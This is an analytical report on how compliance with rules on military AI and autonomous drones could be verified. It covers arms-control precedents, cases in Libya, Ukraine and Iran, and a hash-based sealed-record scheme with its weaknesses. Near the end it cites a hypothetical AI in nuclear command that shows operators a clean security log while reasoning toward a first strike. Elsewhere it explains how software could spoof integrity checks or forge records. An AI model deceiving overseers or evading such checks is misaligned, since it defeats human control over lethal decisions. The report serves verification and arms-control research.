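The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 more than 20 teams spent two days searching it for lessons about AI, according to Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. One of the resulting articles, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

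- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- **Consultation:** states can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- **No oversight.**

The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, had no oversight. Seventeen agreements with verified compliance date from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s, including New START.

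The decline since the 1990s is striking, but the 40 percent figure counts agreements, so a pact between two countries weighs as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The data do not support the article's heading, which presents the figure as 40 percent of "all regulated weapons". The top category is also broader than its definition, since it includes the INF Treaty, whose parties inspected each other, and the SALT agreements, which relied on each side's own satellites.

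Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a political choice, but some agreements may not have needed oversight. The 1817 agreement, presumably the Rush–Bagot pact, limited American and British warships on the Great Lakes, where anyone on the shore could count them. The figures also do not measure whether states kept their promises, so they cannot show how much difference inspectors made.

The article argues that the same major powers that blocked the biological weapons protocol now resist rules on autonomous weapons. This is a fair description of the United States, which openly rejected the protocol, but it is less clear for the others, which never had to state their positions after the US rejection.

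Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same database to study who carries out inspections under 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47 percent of cases. If this pattern holds, an agreement between the United States and China would probably use American and Chinese inspectors, while a treaty among 70 or more countries might well need an institution like the OPCW.

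To get around the reluctance to accuse, they also propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection under a future AI treaty. That could work for the large data centres that train AI models, but it would not help much with drones, whose targeting software can run on a small, very low-power chip.

### Which methods work for software

| Method | Where inspectors used it | Value for autonomous weapons |
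|---|---|---|
| Watching destruction | Chemical weapons, INF | Low for software, because an army can keep a copy |
| Counting objects | Chemical weapons, New START | Good for the number of drones, but not for what they can do |
| Monitoring factory gates | INF | Good for forbidden parts, but misses software that an army installs later |
| Sampling after an attack | Chemical weapons | Low, because the wreckage looks the same in either mode |
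| Exchanging data and notifications | New START | Useful for tests and exercises, if inspectors can check some of the data |
| Choosing items at random | INF, New START | Good, because the owner cannot prepare just a few clean drones |
| Comparing with a benchmark | INF | Promising, but easier to cheat than with missiles |

The neutron benchmark has a fairly close equivalent in software. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. Two governments could agree on a version of a drone's software and record its string. An inspector could later pick a drone at random and check that its software still gave the same string, without reading the code.

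Experts would first have to establish that the approved version of a drone had no autonomous mode, either by reading its code or by testing it thoroughly. This step was easier for the INF inspectors because both sides already knew which missiles were SS-20s. People qualified to assess drones are also expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

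The inspector would also need to be able to trust the reading. If the drone calculated its own string, its software could be written to report the approved one while a different program ran. Inspectors would need to connect their own equipment to the memory chips and make sure there were no hidden ones. The drone's owner would worry that this equipment could copy the code, so both sides would have to examine the equipment beforehand, much as the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree on CargoScan.

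A match would also be valid only at the time of the check, because a drone crew can change software far faster than a Soviet crew could have converted an SS-25 missile into an SS-20.

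## Libya, Ukraine and Iran: judging from outside whether a human chose the target

Because a crew can change a drone's software quickly, investigators may have to judge compliance from the attack itself. UN experts reported that autonomous drones were used in Libya in 2020 but did not establish who or what had chosen the targets. Officials in Ukraine had better evidence in 2026 because they recovered a drone's computer and could read its code. In that year's war with Iran, American commanders said humans approved every target, but this did not establish how carefully those people had checked the software's suggestions.

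### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that explodes close to its target. Its Turkish maker, STM, advertised both a manual and an autonomous mode. In 2020 Turkey supplied it to the government in Tripoli, which was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar.

A panel of experts wrote in a United Nations (2021) report that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon system and wrote that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

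The panel's job was to investigate breaches of the arms embargo, and it did establish that Turkey had sent the drone to Libya. It gave much less support for its claim about autonomy:

- It did not specify which weapon attacked whom. The key sentence refers to ordinary armed drones "or" autonomous weapons, and then adds other loitering munitions.
- It gave no date or place for any attack by a Kargu-2, and did not state that one had killed anybody.
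- "Programmed to attack" may describe what the drones could do, not the mode their crews used.
- A drone that needs no data link may still be attacking a target that an operator marked earlier.

*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that the drones used in Libya might only have locked on to targets and tracked them, as heat-seeking missiles do. The UN panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that they also searched for targets, but the panel gave no technical details to support this.

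The sourcing is thin too. Trimble's Aviation Week article *UN* attributed the claim to a single confidential source cited in a footnote. But that footnote follows a later sentence, about the jamming of Haftar's drones, so it may not cover the Kargu-2.

Some news outlets nevertheless reported that an autonomous weapon might have killed people for the first time, and Stop Killer Robots called on governments to respond. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher who helped bring the passage to public attention, was more careful, saying in The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) that the panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that a drone had harmed someone while acting autonomously.

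Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied it. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that Turkey's armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. He conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". His denial described Turkish procedure, but the panel was writing about the Tripoli government's forces, which had Turkish advisers. STM's chief executive said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack, according to The EurAsian Times. The company had an interest in advertising autonomy to customers and in denying it after the UN report, so neither statement is strong evidence.

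Investigators could probably have determined whether a human chose the target from an unexploded Kargu-2 with a readable memory, if it held the mode setting and the time of the operator's last command. They would then have needed the matching data from the control unit, or testimony from its crew. The panel was unlikely to get either. It complained that Turkey had not answered its questions about arms supplies in any detail.

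### How machine vision finishes an attack in Ukraine

Jamming gives both armies in Ukraine a reason to automate. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video, and the enemy can cut the radio link just before impact. The link may also fail without jamming when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Many drones therefore carry a small computer that can take over:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy and sees, for example, a truck on the video.
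2. The pilot marks the truck, and the software stores what it looks like.
3. The software finds the truck again in each new video frame and steers towards it.
4. The link fails, and the pilot can no longer correct or cancel the attack.
5. The drone flies the last stretch alone and hits the truck.

Ukrainian companies such as NORDA Dynamics sell add-on modules that do this for cheap drones, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*.

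The drone has not selected anything in this sequence, so it would not be autonomous under most definitions. That changes if the software performs more of the steps. The Dutch government's 2017 definition, quoted by the research project Intimacies of Remote Warfare, covers only weapons that people deploy knowing they cannot stop the attack once it has begun.

| What happens | Pentagon directive | Geneva text, September 2026 | Dutch definition, 2017 |
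|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot marks a truck, the link fails and the drone hits that truck | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, unless the drone can also select targets | Not autonomous |
| Planners choose a fuel depot and the drone picks a tank there | Depends on whether the tanks count as a selected group | Depends on the same question | Autonomous if nobody can stop it |
| The drone searches an area and attacks any truck it finds | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous if nobody can stop it |

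Even in the first case, the software may follow the wrong truck if the marked one passes under a bridge and a similar one comes out. No definition handles this error well, because no human chose the second truck and the drone was not designed to select it.

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. A year later, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reported that pilots still flew the drones manually and that neural networks steered only the last stretch. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, military insiders and analysts, concluded that no weapon yet combined navigation, target selection and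 attack without a pilot. Software for navigation, object recognition and help with targeting was already available separately and increasingly common.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the American think tank CSIS, estimates that about 10 to 20 percent of drone strikes succeed without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent succeed with it. An army would then need one or two drones for each successful strike instead of five to ten. These estimates are rough, and a strike can count as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The estimated gain comes from software that guides a drone, so armies would keep much of it under a ban on software that chooses whom to attack.

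Drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect, make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). This weakens the argument that drones need autonomy at short range because of jamming. Another argument for autonomous weapons is that they may help armies that are short of soldiers, as Blanchard points out in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*.

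### From Chasiv Yar to Zaporizhzhia

The earliest reported case of drones in Ukraine selecting human targets by themselves relies on the account of one Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He said that ten drones in "Terminator mode" had cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar and killed some of them. The test reportedly took place in mid-2024 but did not become public until June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. A developer may gain customers from such a story, and drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video to check it against.

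The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, lists what Ukrainian officials and experts found:

- The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
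- It carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer was not encrypted. Experts could see the terrain images it used for navigation, and said its code showed which kinds of targets it had learned to recognise.

The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody steered the drone at the end of its flight, though a drone flying to preset coordinates wouldn't need one either. But the code suggests that this drone could pick a target. According to The Insider, operators had chosen the petrol station, and the software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks.

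All this evidence comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed Nvidia modules in the wreckage of two Russian drones, but the published article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. Independent experts would also need to examine that drone's code.

The deaths do not show that a machine chose to attack people. Andrew Kramer reported in The New York Times that the drone crashed into a wall as it tried to reach the station. The victims probably died because its navigation failed. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. There may have been no human in the loop during the final approach, but people had still decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and whether that decision was lawful does not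 depend on the drone's software.

Meduza reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country's forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from attacks using these systems were known by August.

In the most recent case, it is harder to tell whether a human chose the target. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reported that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find and select targets without an operator. An adviser to Ukraine's president said that drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). A drone that hits an apartment block may have misidentified the building as its target or gone off course and come down there,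 and the damage would look the same either way.

### Approving a machine's list in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military said it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, confirmed that they used AI tools to sort through large amounts of data. He said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

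The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon's Maven system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. According to Small Wars Journal, AI may help American forces detect, identify and prioritise targets, while a human keeps the authority to attack. Cooper's statement officially confirms that AI assisted the campaign, but it is not independent evidence of how well officers checked the AI's output.

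This is decision support, so it would not breach a ban on autonomous weapons. If an officer approves a building from a list and a missile flies to its coordinates, a human has chosen the target, even if the officer looked at it for only five seconds. A rule for target lists would also have to require that the officer have enough time and information to reject the machine's suggestion, and feel free to do so.

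The pace of an air campaign is weak evidence of whether a human chose the targets. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before, and several teams could have shared the work, so even a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, could have left time for careful review. Better evidence would be how long officers spent on each target, what they saw and how many suggestions they rejected, but outsiders don't have this information.

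On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 100 people, according to Iranian officials. American newspapers reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed outdated target data. Those reports did not establish that AI had proposed the target. Outdated data can mislead a human analyst as easily as a program, and missile fragments can't show whether the mistake was a person's or a program's.

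### What outside evidence can reveal

Kallenborn (2025) argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that verification should focus on what happens in combat, because autonomous software is easy to hide beforehand. He expects investigators to combine several weak clues.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | Whether the drone could receive commands, and sometimes its code and flight logs | Encryption or self-destruction may leave nothing to read |
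| Video | Whether the drone searched, changed course or switched targets | A human pilot can make the same movements, and armies choose which footage to publish |
| Radio monitoring | Whether the drone was exchanging signals during the attack | A drone on a fibre-optic cable is also silent, and a live link may carry only video |
| Reaction times | Whether the drone responded faster than a person could | Software can add a delay, and a person may have approved the response in advance |

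Computer chips are weaker evidence about a weapon's autonomy than they once seemed. Kryzhanivska reports that Russian autonomous systems run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer that costs about $100. This weakens Kallenborn's claim that the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence against autonomy. The presence of an AI chip also proves little. Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia module in a Russian Shahed-type drone, but UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reported only that the module was "believed" to enable target recognition.

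The size of an attack may help show whether a human chose the target. Kallenborn doubts that people could steer hundreds of drones individually, especially if the drones adapt to events together. However, the drones may be following preset routes, and Newser describes a Ukrainian system that lets one operator manage dozens of them.

Combined evidence can make one explanation much more likely. If a drone had no receiver or cable, carried readable code that searches for vehicles, and turned towards a truck that had only just arrived, it almost certainly found its target on its own. Investigators will seldom recover all of this evidence from one attack.

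None of these methods can reveal what a human operator saw or understood before approving a target, or whether a commander would have accepted a refusal. They also do little to help an army prove that it obeyed the rules. If its pilot marked a truck two seconds before jamming cut the link, the only proof may be in the army's own records.

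## Checking human control after an attack: the sealed-record proposal

An army's records could show whether an operator chose a target, but the army could edit them before anyone else saw them. The sealed-record scheme, which Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013, would expose such editing. The army would keep its records secret and give an international body only a short code computed from each one. If the army later changed a record, the record would no longer match its code. Altmann restated the scheme with some additions in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). The scheme could catch altered records and shots that nobody ordered, but it could not show whether an operator had thought about an attack before approving it.

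### Why inspecting the weapon beforehand fails

To find out whether a drone can attack by itself, an inspector would have to examine its software, which armies are unlikely to allow. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, concedes that even well-documented software is hard to interpret, and that an army could deliberately obscure or encrypt it. An inspector can't always tell from the hardware either. A vehicle with no cockpit and no radio link is presumably autonomous, but a vehicle with a link may still be able to attack without using it.

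Armies have good reason to keep the code secret, because an enemy that learned how a drone recognises tanks could disguise its own tanks to avoid detection. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, warn that nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy find countermeasures.

Reading the code might not answer the question anyway, because software that recognises targets usually relies on a huge set of numbers learned from examples. Mittelsteadt (2021) points out in *AI Verification* that even the best engineers may be unable to decipher such software.

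An inspection would also be valid only until the army changed the software. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem.

Mittelsteadt tries to make inspection less intrusive by dividing a drone's software into open zones and closed ones. The part that releases the weapon would be in an open zone, and inspectors would trace every route by which a command to fire could reach it. If a command could come from a closed zone, they would have to assume that AI might have sent it. If commands could arrive only through a short, readable "checkpoint" that accepts them from the operator's radio link, AI elsewhere on the drone could not fire the weapon. The army could then keep its navigation and target recognition software secret.

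This might work for newly designed weapons, but Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many existing ones are too interconnected to divide up easily. Harack and colleagues note that a country could also cheat by having an automated system elsewhere send the command to fire. The checkpoint would let the command through because it came over the operator's link, even though no person had sent it.

Other proposed devices would reveal or prevent changes to a drone's software after an inspection. Mittelsteadt suggests a device on the drone that regularly broadcasts a code computed from its software, or a sensor that detects program changes from the faint radiation a running processor emits. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that run only licensed software, and hardware that permanently ties one AI model to one drone. Such hardware would also block legitimate updates, which armies need often. Harack and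 colleagues consider all these locks speculative and think the most realistic version might take several years of focused work.

Gubrud proposes checking individual attacks rather than the weapons themselves. Inspectors can't establish that a drone has no autonomous mode, but an army may be able to show that a person ordered a particular attack. A treaty could therefore require human control over every attack and make each army keep evidence of it.

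### How a hash seals a record

The seal on a record is a hash, the same kind of short code that could show whether a drone's software has changed. A computer stores every file, whether text or video, as a string of numbers. A hash function cuts these numbers into blocks and mixes each block into a running result, so that every part of the file affects the final code. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a code of 64 characters. In Mittelsteadt's example, it turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis in the King James Version into a code beginning with 675d7731.

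The same file always gives the same hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

Nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash, because 64 characters are far too few to contain it. In practice, nobody can find a second file with the same hash either, so a forger can't doctor a video and then adjust it until the hash matches. SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible results, far too many to find a match by trying one file after another. Some older hash functions turned out to have weaknesses, so a treaty should let its parties switch to a newer one.

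A hash hides a file only if nobody can guess what the file contains. If a record contained only "fire, 14:02:14", an enemy could compute the hash for every second of the day and see which one matched. A minute of battlefield video contains too much random detail to guess this way.

### The scheme step by step

Every remotely operated weapon would be subject to the scheme, and its owner would have to register it with a treaty body. Gubrud and Altmann would also apply the scheme to the defensive autonomous weapons that their treaty would permit. An attack would go through these steps:

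1. **Unlocking.** The operator and the commander use physical keys that contain codes for their identities. The weapon does not work without them.
2. **Recording the operator.** The control station saves what was on the operator's screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and all the commands. The recording starts just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the command to attack.
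3. **Recording the weapon.** The weapon saves its own data, including when it fired.
4. **Sealing.** The station and the weapon each compute a hash of their record. A "glass box" at the station stores the first hash with the time of the command. Another glass box on the weapon stores the second hash with the time of the shot.
5. **Linking.** Immediately after the attack, the station's glass box sends its hash and time to the weapon's glass box. If they arrive, the station and the weapon were in contact.
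6. **Collecting.** Inspectors from the treaty body visit from time to time, check the glass boxes and copy the hashes and times. Altmann would also allow them to download these through a secure channel.
7. **Disclosing.** Months later, the treaty body asks for the full records of certain attacks. It picks them at random or because something looked suspicious.
8. **Comparing.** The treaty body computes the hashes again and compares them with the stored ones. It checks that the command came before the shot, then examines what the operator saw and did.

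The glass boxes are so named because any party may examine their hardware and software to confirm that they do only what the treaty allows.

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a thief who broke into the treaty body's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but the times stored with them would reveal when each station had attacked and how often. Harack and colleagues mention a remedy called a Merkle tree. The army would combine the hashes in pairs, compute a new hash for each pair, repeat this until one hash remained, and send only that one to the treaty body. If there were 1,000 attacks in a day, the army could later prove that a particular record was among that day's records by disclosing only that record and about ten hashes.

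### One strike and three outcomes

Suppose an army's drone fires a missile at a truck on 3 March and then returns to base. The other side claims that software chose the truck.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | The operator selects the truck on the screen |
| 14:02:14 | The operator gives the command to fire |
| 14:02:15 | The missile leaves the drone, and the drone's glass box stores the time |
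| 14:02:17 | The station's glass box stores the time of the command and the hash of the operator's record, which begins with 7c1e |
| 14:02:18 | The drone's glass box receives a copy of that time and hash |

Inspectors copy the contents of both glass boxes three weeks later. In September the treaty body asks for the records. The operator's record again gives a hash that begins with 7c1e, and the drone's record also matches its hash. The command came one second before the shot, and the video shows that the operator fired nine seconds after selecting the truck. The army therefore has good evidence that a person ordered the attack.

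Suppose the original video showed a school bus beside the truck, and the army erased the bus in April. The edited file's hash begins with 09b4, which doesn't match the original hash, so the treaty body knows that this is not the file from 3 March. It can't tell from the hash what changed, and the army may blame a damaged disk. The treaty would need a rule for such cases, probably one that treats a missing or mismatched record as a breach unless the army can show an innocent cause. Otherwise a guilty army could destroy its records and claim to have lost them.

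**A shot before its command.** Finally, suppose the drone fired by itself at 14:02:12, and the operator pressed the button two seconds later to cover this up. Nobody has edited the records, so both hashes match. But the drone's glass box shows the shot came before the command, so the command can't have caused it.

This check requires accurate clocks. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by more than a second a day, so after a few days even an honest army's records might show a shot before its command. The glass boxes would need better clocks or frequent synchronisation. They could not rely only on satellite navigation signals for the time, because armies jam and fake them.

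### Ways around the scheme

A matching hash shows that the army hasn't changed a record since sealing it, but the record may have been false from the start. An army could let software choose the targets and add a fake video of an operator's hands. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They rely on the keys, the matching times and the glass boxes to make forgery harder. The station also seals the record within seconds, which leaves a forger little time, but software could add a prepared video to the drone's live footage that quickly. Altmann calls for a systematic study of cheating.

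The easiest way to fake human control would be to have a soldier sit at the controls and press the button whenever the software suggested a target, with no need for a fake video.

An honest operator who trusts the software too much might behave in the same way. Gubrud and Altmann would require one deliberate action to select the target and another to attack it, perhaps with a confirmation step between the operator and the system. Clicking twice can become as habitual as clicking once, but investigators could at least detect the habit from the records, which would show how long the operator looked at each target and how many suggestions the operator rejected. If 300 records showed an average of two seconds per target and no rejections, the army could hardly claim that the operator was making decisions. Outsiders had no such figures for the air campaign against Iran. The scheme would not have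 provided them for bombs dropped from crewed aircraft, which it doesn't cover.

**Undeclared weapons.** An army could leave some drones off the register and use them for autonomous attacks. Altmann would look for them through inspections of bases, observers at military exercises, witnesses and internet searches. Gubrud expects national intelligence agencies to notice any programme large enough to threaten another country's security. The scheme would make an undeclared drone easier to condemn, because using an unregistered weapon would itself be a breach. Investigators who found wreckage without a glass box would not have to prove that the drone was autonomous, though they would still have to prove whose it was.

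The number of drones is a more serious problem. Kallenborn reports that both Russia and Ukraine have built more than a million. Checking one percent of a million drones would require 10,000 inspections, and many of the drones would be gone before an inspector reached them. Altmann's claim that the scheme would add negligible cost is convincing for a drone that costs millions of dollars, but less so for one that costs a few hundred. Concentrating on the glass boxes in control stations may be more practical, since they are fewer and last longer.

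**Weapons destroyed in the attack.** A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own glass box. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station then compute and store both hashes. This saves the data, but the attacker's station now supplies both hashes, so the treaty body loses an independent source. The treaty body also gets no record of the impact from the drone, though the country under attack might be able to supply the time from its own cameras.

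In the original scheme, the station's glass box contacts the weapon only after the attack, which fails if the link has been lost. Suppose a pilot marks a truck at 14:02:10, jamming cuts the link at 14:02:12, and the drone hits the truck at 14:02:15. A lawful attack like this would leave the same gap in the evidence as an autonomous one. One solution is to seal the pilot's choice and send its hash to the drone before the final approach. Harack and colleagues also suggest that weapons could send out hashes continuously. Either method could show that the pilot had marked a truck, but not that the drone hit the same one.

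Gubrud and Altmann's own standard is stricter and requires an operator who lacks "positive control" over the choice of target and the attack to refuse to use the weapon. This might rule out many of the drones in Ukraine that finish an attack alone after the link to the operator fails, and neither army is likely to give them up during the war.

**Armed groups.** Militias and terrorists would not register their drones. Gubrud and Altmann would require governments to outlaw autonomous weapons on their territory and to stop transferring them, which might reduce the supply. But Kallenborn notes that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball guns that find and shoot targets by themselves. The scheme does little about homemade weapons like these. A government could also give unregistered drones to a militia and deny any part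 in the attacks.

An honest army might also refuse to disclose its records. Altmann expects disclosure to be delayed by some months, probably not much more than a year, so that the information no longer affects the fighting. The war in Ukraine has lasted much longer than that, and a video from its first year could still show an enemy how operators search for targets. Harack and colleagues warn that human reviewers would inevitably learn more than they needed to about an army's operations, staff and equipment. Ideally, a computer would check the records and report only the result. But the computer would have to apply legal rules to a battlefield video, which Harack and colleagues expect to be extremely difficult.

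### How many operators does a swarm need?

The treaty body could not examine every attack, so it would need a way to choose which records to request. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, and for swarms that split into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control.

Suppose a swarm carries out 200 attacks in 30 seconds, and each attack requires ten seconds of one person's full attention. One operator can handle three attacks in that time, so the army would need 67 operators.

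| Attention per attack | Attacks per operator in 30 seconds | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 67 |
| 5 seconds | 6 | 34 |
| 2 seconds | 15 | 14 |
| 1 second | 30 | 7 |

Investigators could also do the calculation in reverse. If the records contain the identity codes of only 12 operators, those operators had 360 seconds of attention between them, or 1.8 seconds for each attack. An operator could press a button in that time but could hardly tell an army truck from a civilian one.

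The test assumes that the operators made their decisions during those 30 seconds. But they might have marked 200 parked trucks beforehand and then sent all the drones in at once. At ten seconds per truck, twelve operators could mark them all in less than three minutes. An observer on the ground would see the same attack either way, but the command times in the sealed records would show when the operators had made their choices. If the targets were moving vehicles that had only just appeared, earlier approval would be much less plausible.

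The treaty must also require a separate decision for each target, as Gubrud and Altmann propose. Under the Geneva text, planners can choose a specific group of targets. If 200 tanks count as one group, a single operator could approve the whole attack.

### Comparison with Kallenborn's proposal

Unlike sealed records, the methods Kallenborn proposes require no help from the attacker. Besides physical clues from an attack, investigators could look for intercepted orders. They could also study an army's doctrine, training and organisation, since an army has to prepare its people to use an autonomous weapon. This background can make an accusation more or less plausible, but it reveals little about a particular attack.

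Kallenborn's approach works even against armed groups and countries that never joined the treaty. It is much less useful to an innocent army that wants to clear its name. Sealed records could clear it, but only if the army had installed the glass boxes before the attack and was willing to disclose what happened.

The two approaches work better together. If radio monitors and video suggested that a swarm had reacted too fast for its operators, the treaty body could ask for the sealed records of that attack. A country that refused would look guilty, even if the outside evidence was fairly weak. Kallenborn expects his approach to discourage the most flagrant uses of autonomous weapons rather than prevent all use.

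### Can methods for data centres be applied to drones?

Much of the research on AI verification in 2025 and 2026 concerned large AI systems. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips for months, which gives inspectors something to count. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six sources of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
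- devices that intercept the data moving between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

In one version, the owner of a data centre declares what its chips have been doing. Inspectors pick parts of the declared work at random and rerun them on computers that both sides trust. They then add up the chip time the declared work required and check whether enough time is unaccounted for to have trained a forbidden model.

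Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data centres today, but that about five years of serious effort would make this possible. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort.

These methods don't carry over to drones mainly because of scale. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave out small uses of computing power, and note that small AI models may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Their methods rely partly on sampling and estimates, which can miss small violations. If sensors can account for 99 percent of the work in a data centre with 10,000 chips, the remaining one percent is equivalent to the work of 100 chips, which is probably plenty to train software that recognises trucks. The finished software can then run on a drone's small processor, far from any data centre.

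In 2021 Mittelsteadt proposed a simpler test, in which inspectors would look for specialised AI chips on the weapon itself. He warned that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones, and Russia's use of a hobbyist's computer has since confirmed this. The test may still be useful for larger weapons that must process a lot of data quickly.

Common hardware can sometimes enforce a simple rule. Harack and colleagues give the example of consumer satellite navigation receivers, which must shut down above a certain speed or altitude so that they can't guide long-range missiles. An unlawful attack is harder for a processor to detect. The processor would have to run extra checks during the attack, and an army would not accept a drone that shut down by mistake.

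Data-centre methods would be more useful for decision support. A large language model that suggests targets or drafts nuclear options runs on many powerful chips, so inspectors might be able to confirm which model an army used and whether it kept the required logs. Harack and colleagues think an army might one day be able to prove it had followed such rules without revealing where its computers are.

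*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes a similar use of seals for large AI systems. Developers would give an independent body cryptographic seals of their models at successive stages of training, without revealing the models. As with an attack record, the seals would not prove that the developer had handed over everything.

Whistleblowing may be the easiest method to transfer. Baker and colleagues say it works best when a violation needs many accomplices, some of them not fully loyal. Programmers, mechanics and drone crews would all know something about an autonomous mode. Gubrud and Altmann would make soldiers and citizens legally responsible for reporting violations. But reporting one's own army during a war would take great courage, and a small secret unit might contain nobody willing to do it.

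*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that diplomats cannot solve these problems alone. Older treaties relied on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings under the INF Treaty, but there is no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will behave dangerously. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help develop one. They also suggest testing whether computing power is a better guide to danger in military AI than in AI generally. If it is, a treaty could limit the computing power of military systems. Such a limit seems unlikely to work for small drones but is more plausible for large planning systems.

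The sealed-record scheme avoids part of the problem that Fujimoto and Benz describe, because the treaty body only has to find out whether a command came before a shot, not predict what the software will do. But Fujimoto and Benz also imagine an AI system in nuclear command that shows its operators a flawless log of security checks while it reasons towards a first strike. Their example is hypothetical, but it suggests that the glass boxes should take the command directly from the operator's physical controls, so that the software that finds targets cannot write the record of who chose them.

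### What exists so far

Much of the technology for sealed records already exists. Altmann points out that armed forces routinely record their remote-controlled attacks and that hashing software is widely used. Harack and colleagues agree that the scheme would require some changes to how armed forces handle their data but no speculative technology.

There is no public record of anyone building a glass box for a weapon or testing the whole scheme on a real drone. In 2024, eleven years after the original proposal, Altmann listed developing the boxes as future work, along with rules for weapons that explode and for automatic defence guns. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a four-page overview by an international panel of researchers, discussed challenges and possible solutions but did not propose a verification system.

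Methods for data centres are not ready either. Some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips, but Baker and colleagues report that many of the other technologies still have to be built or tested against determined cheating. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, which summarises a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, describes verification devices on chips as not yet widely available. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is a working draft, and its proposal for checking existing data centres depends on someone already tracking the chips. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often work without those methods.

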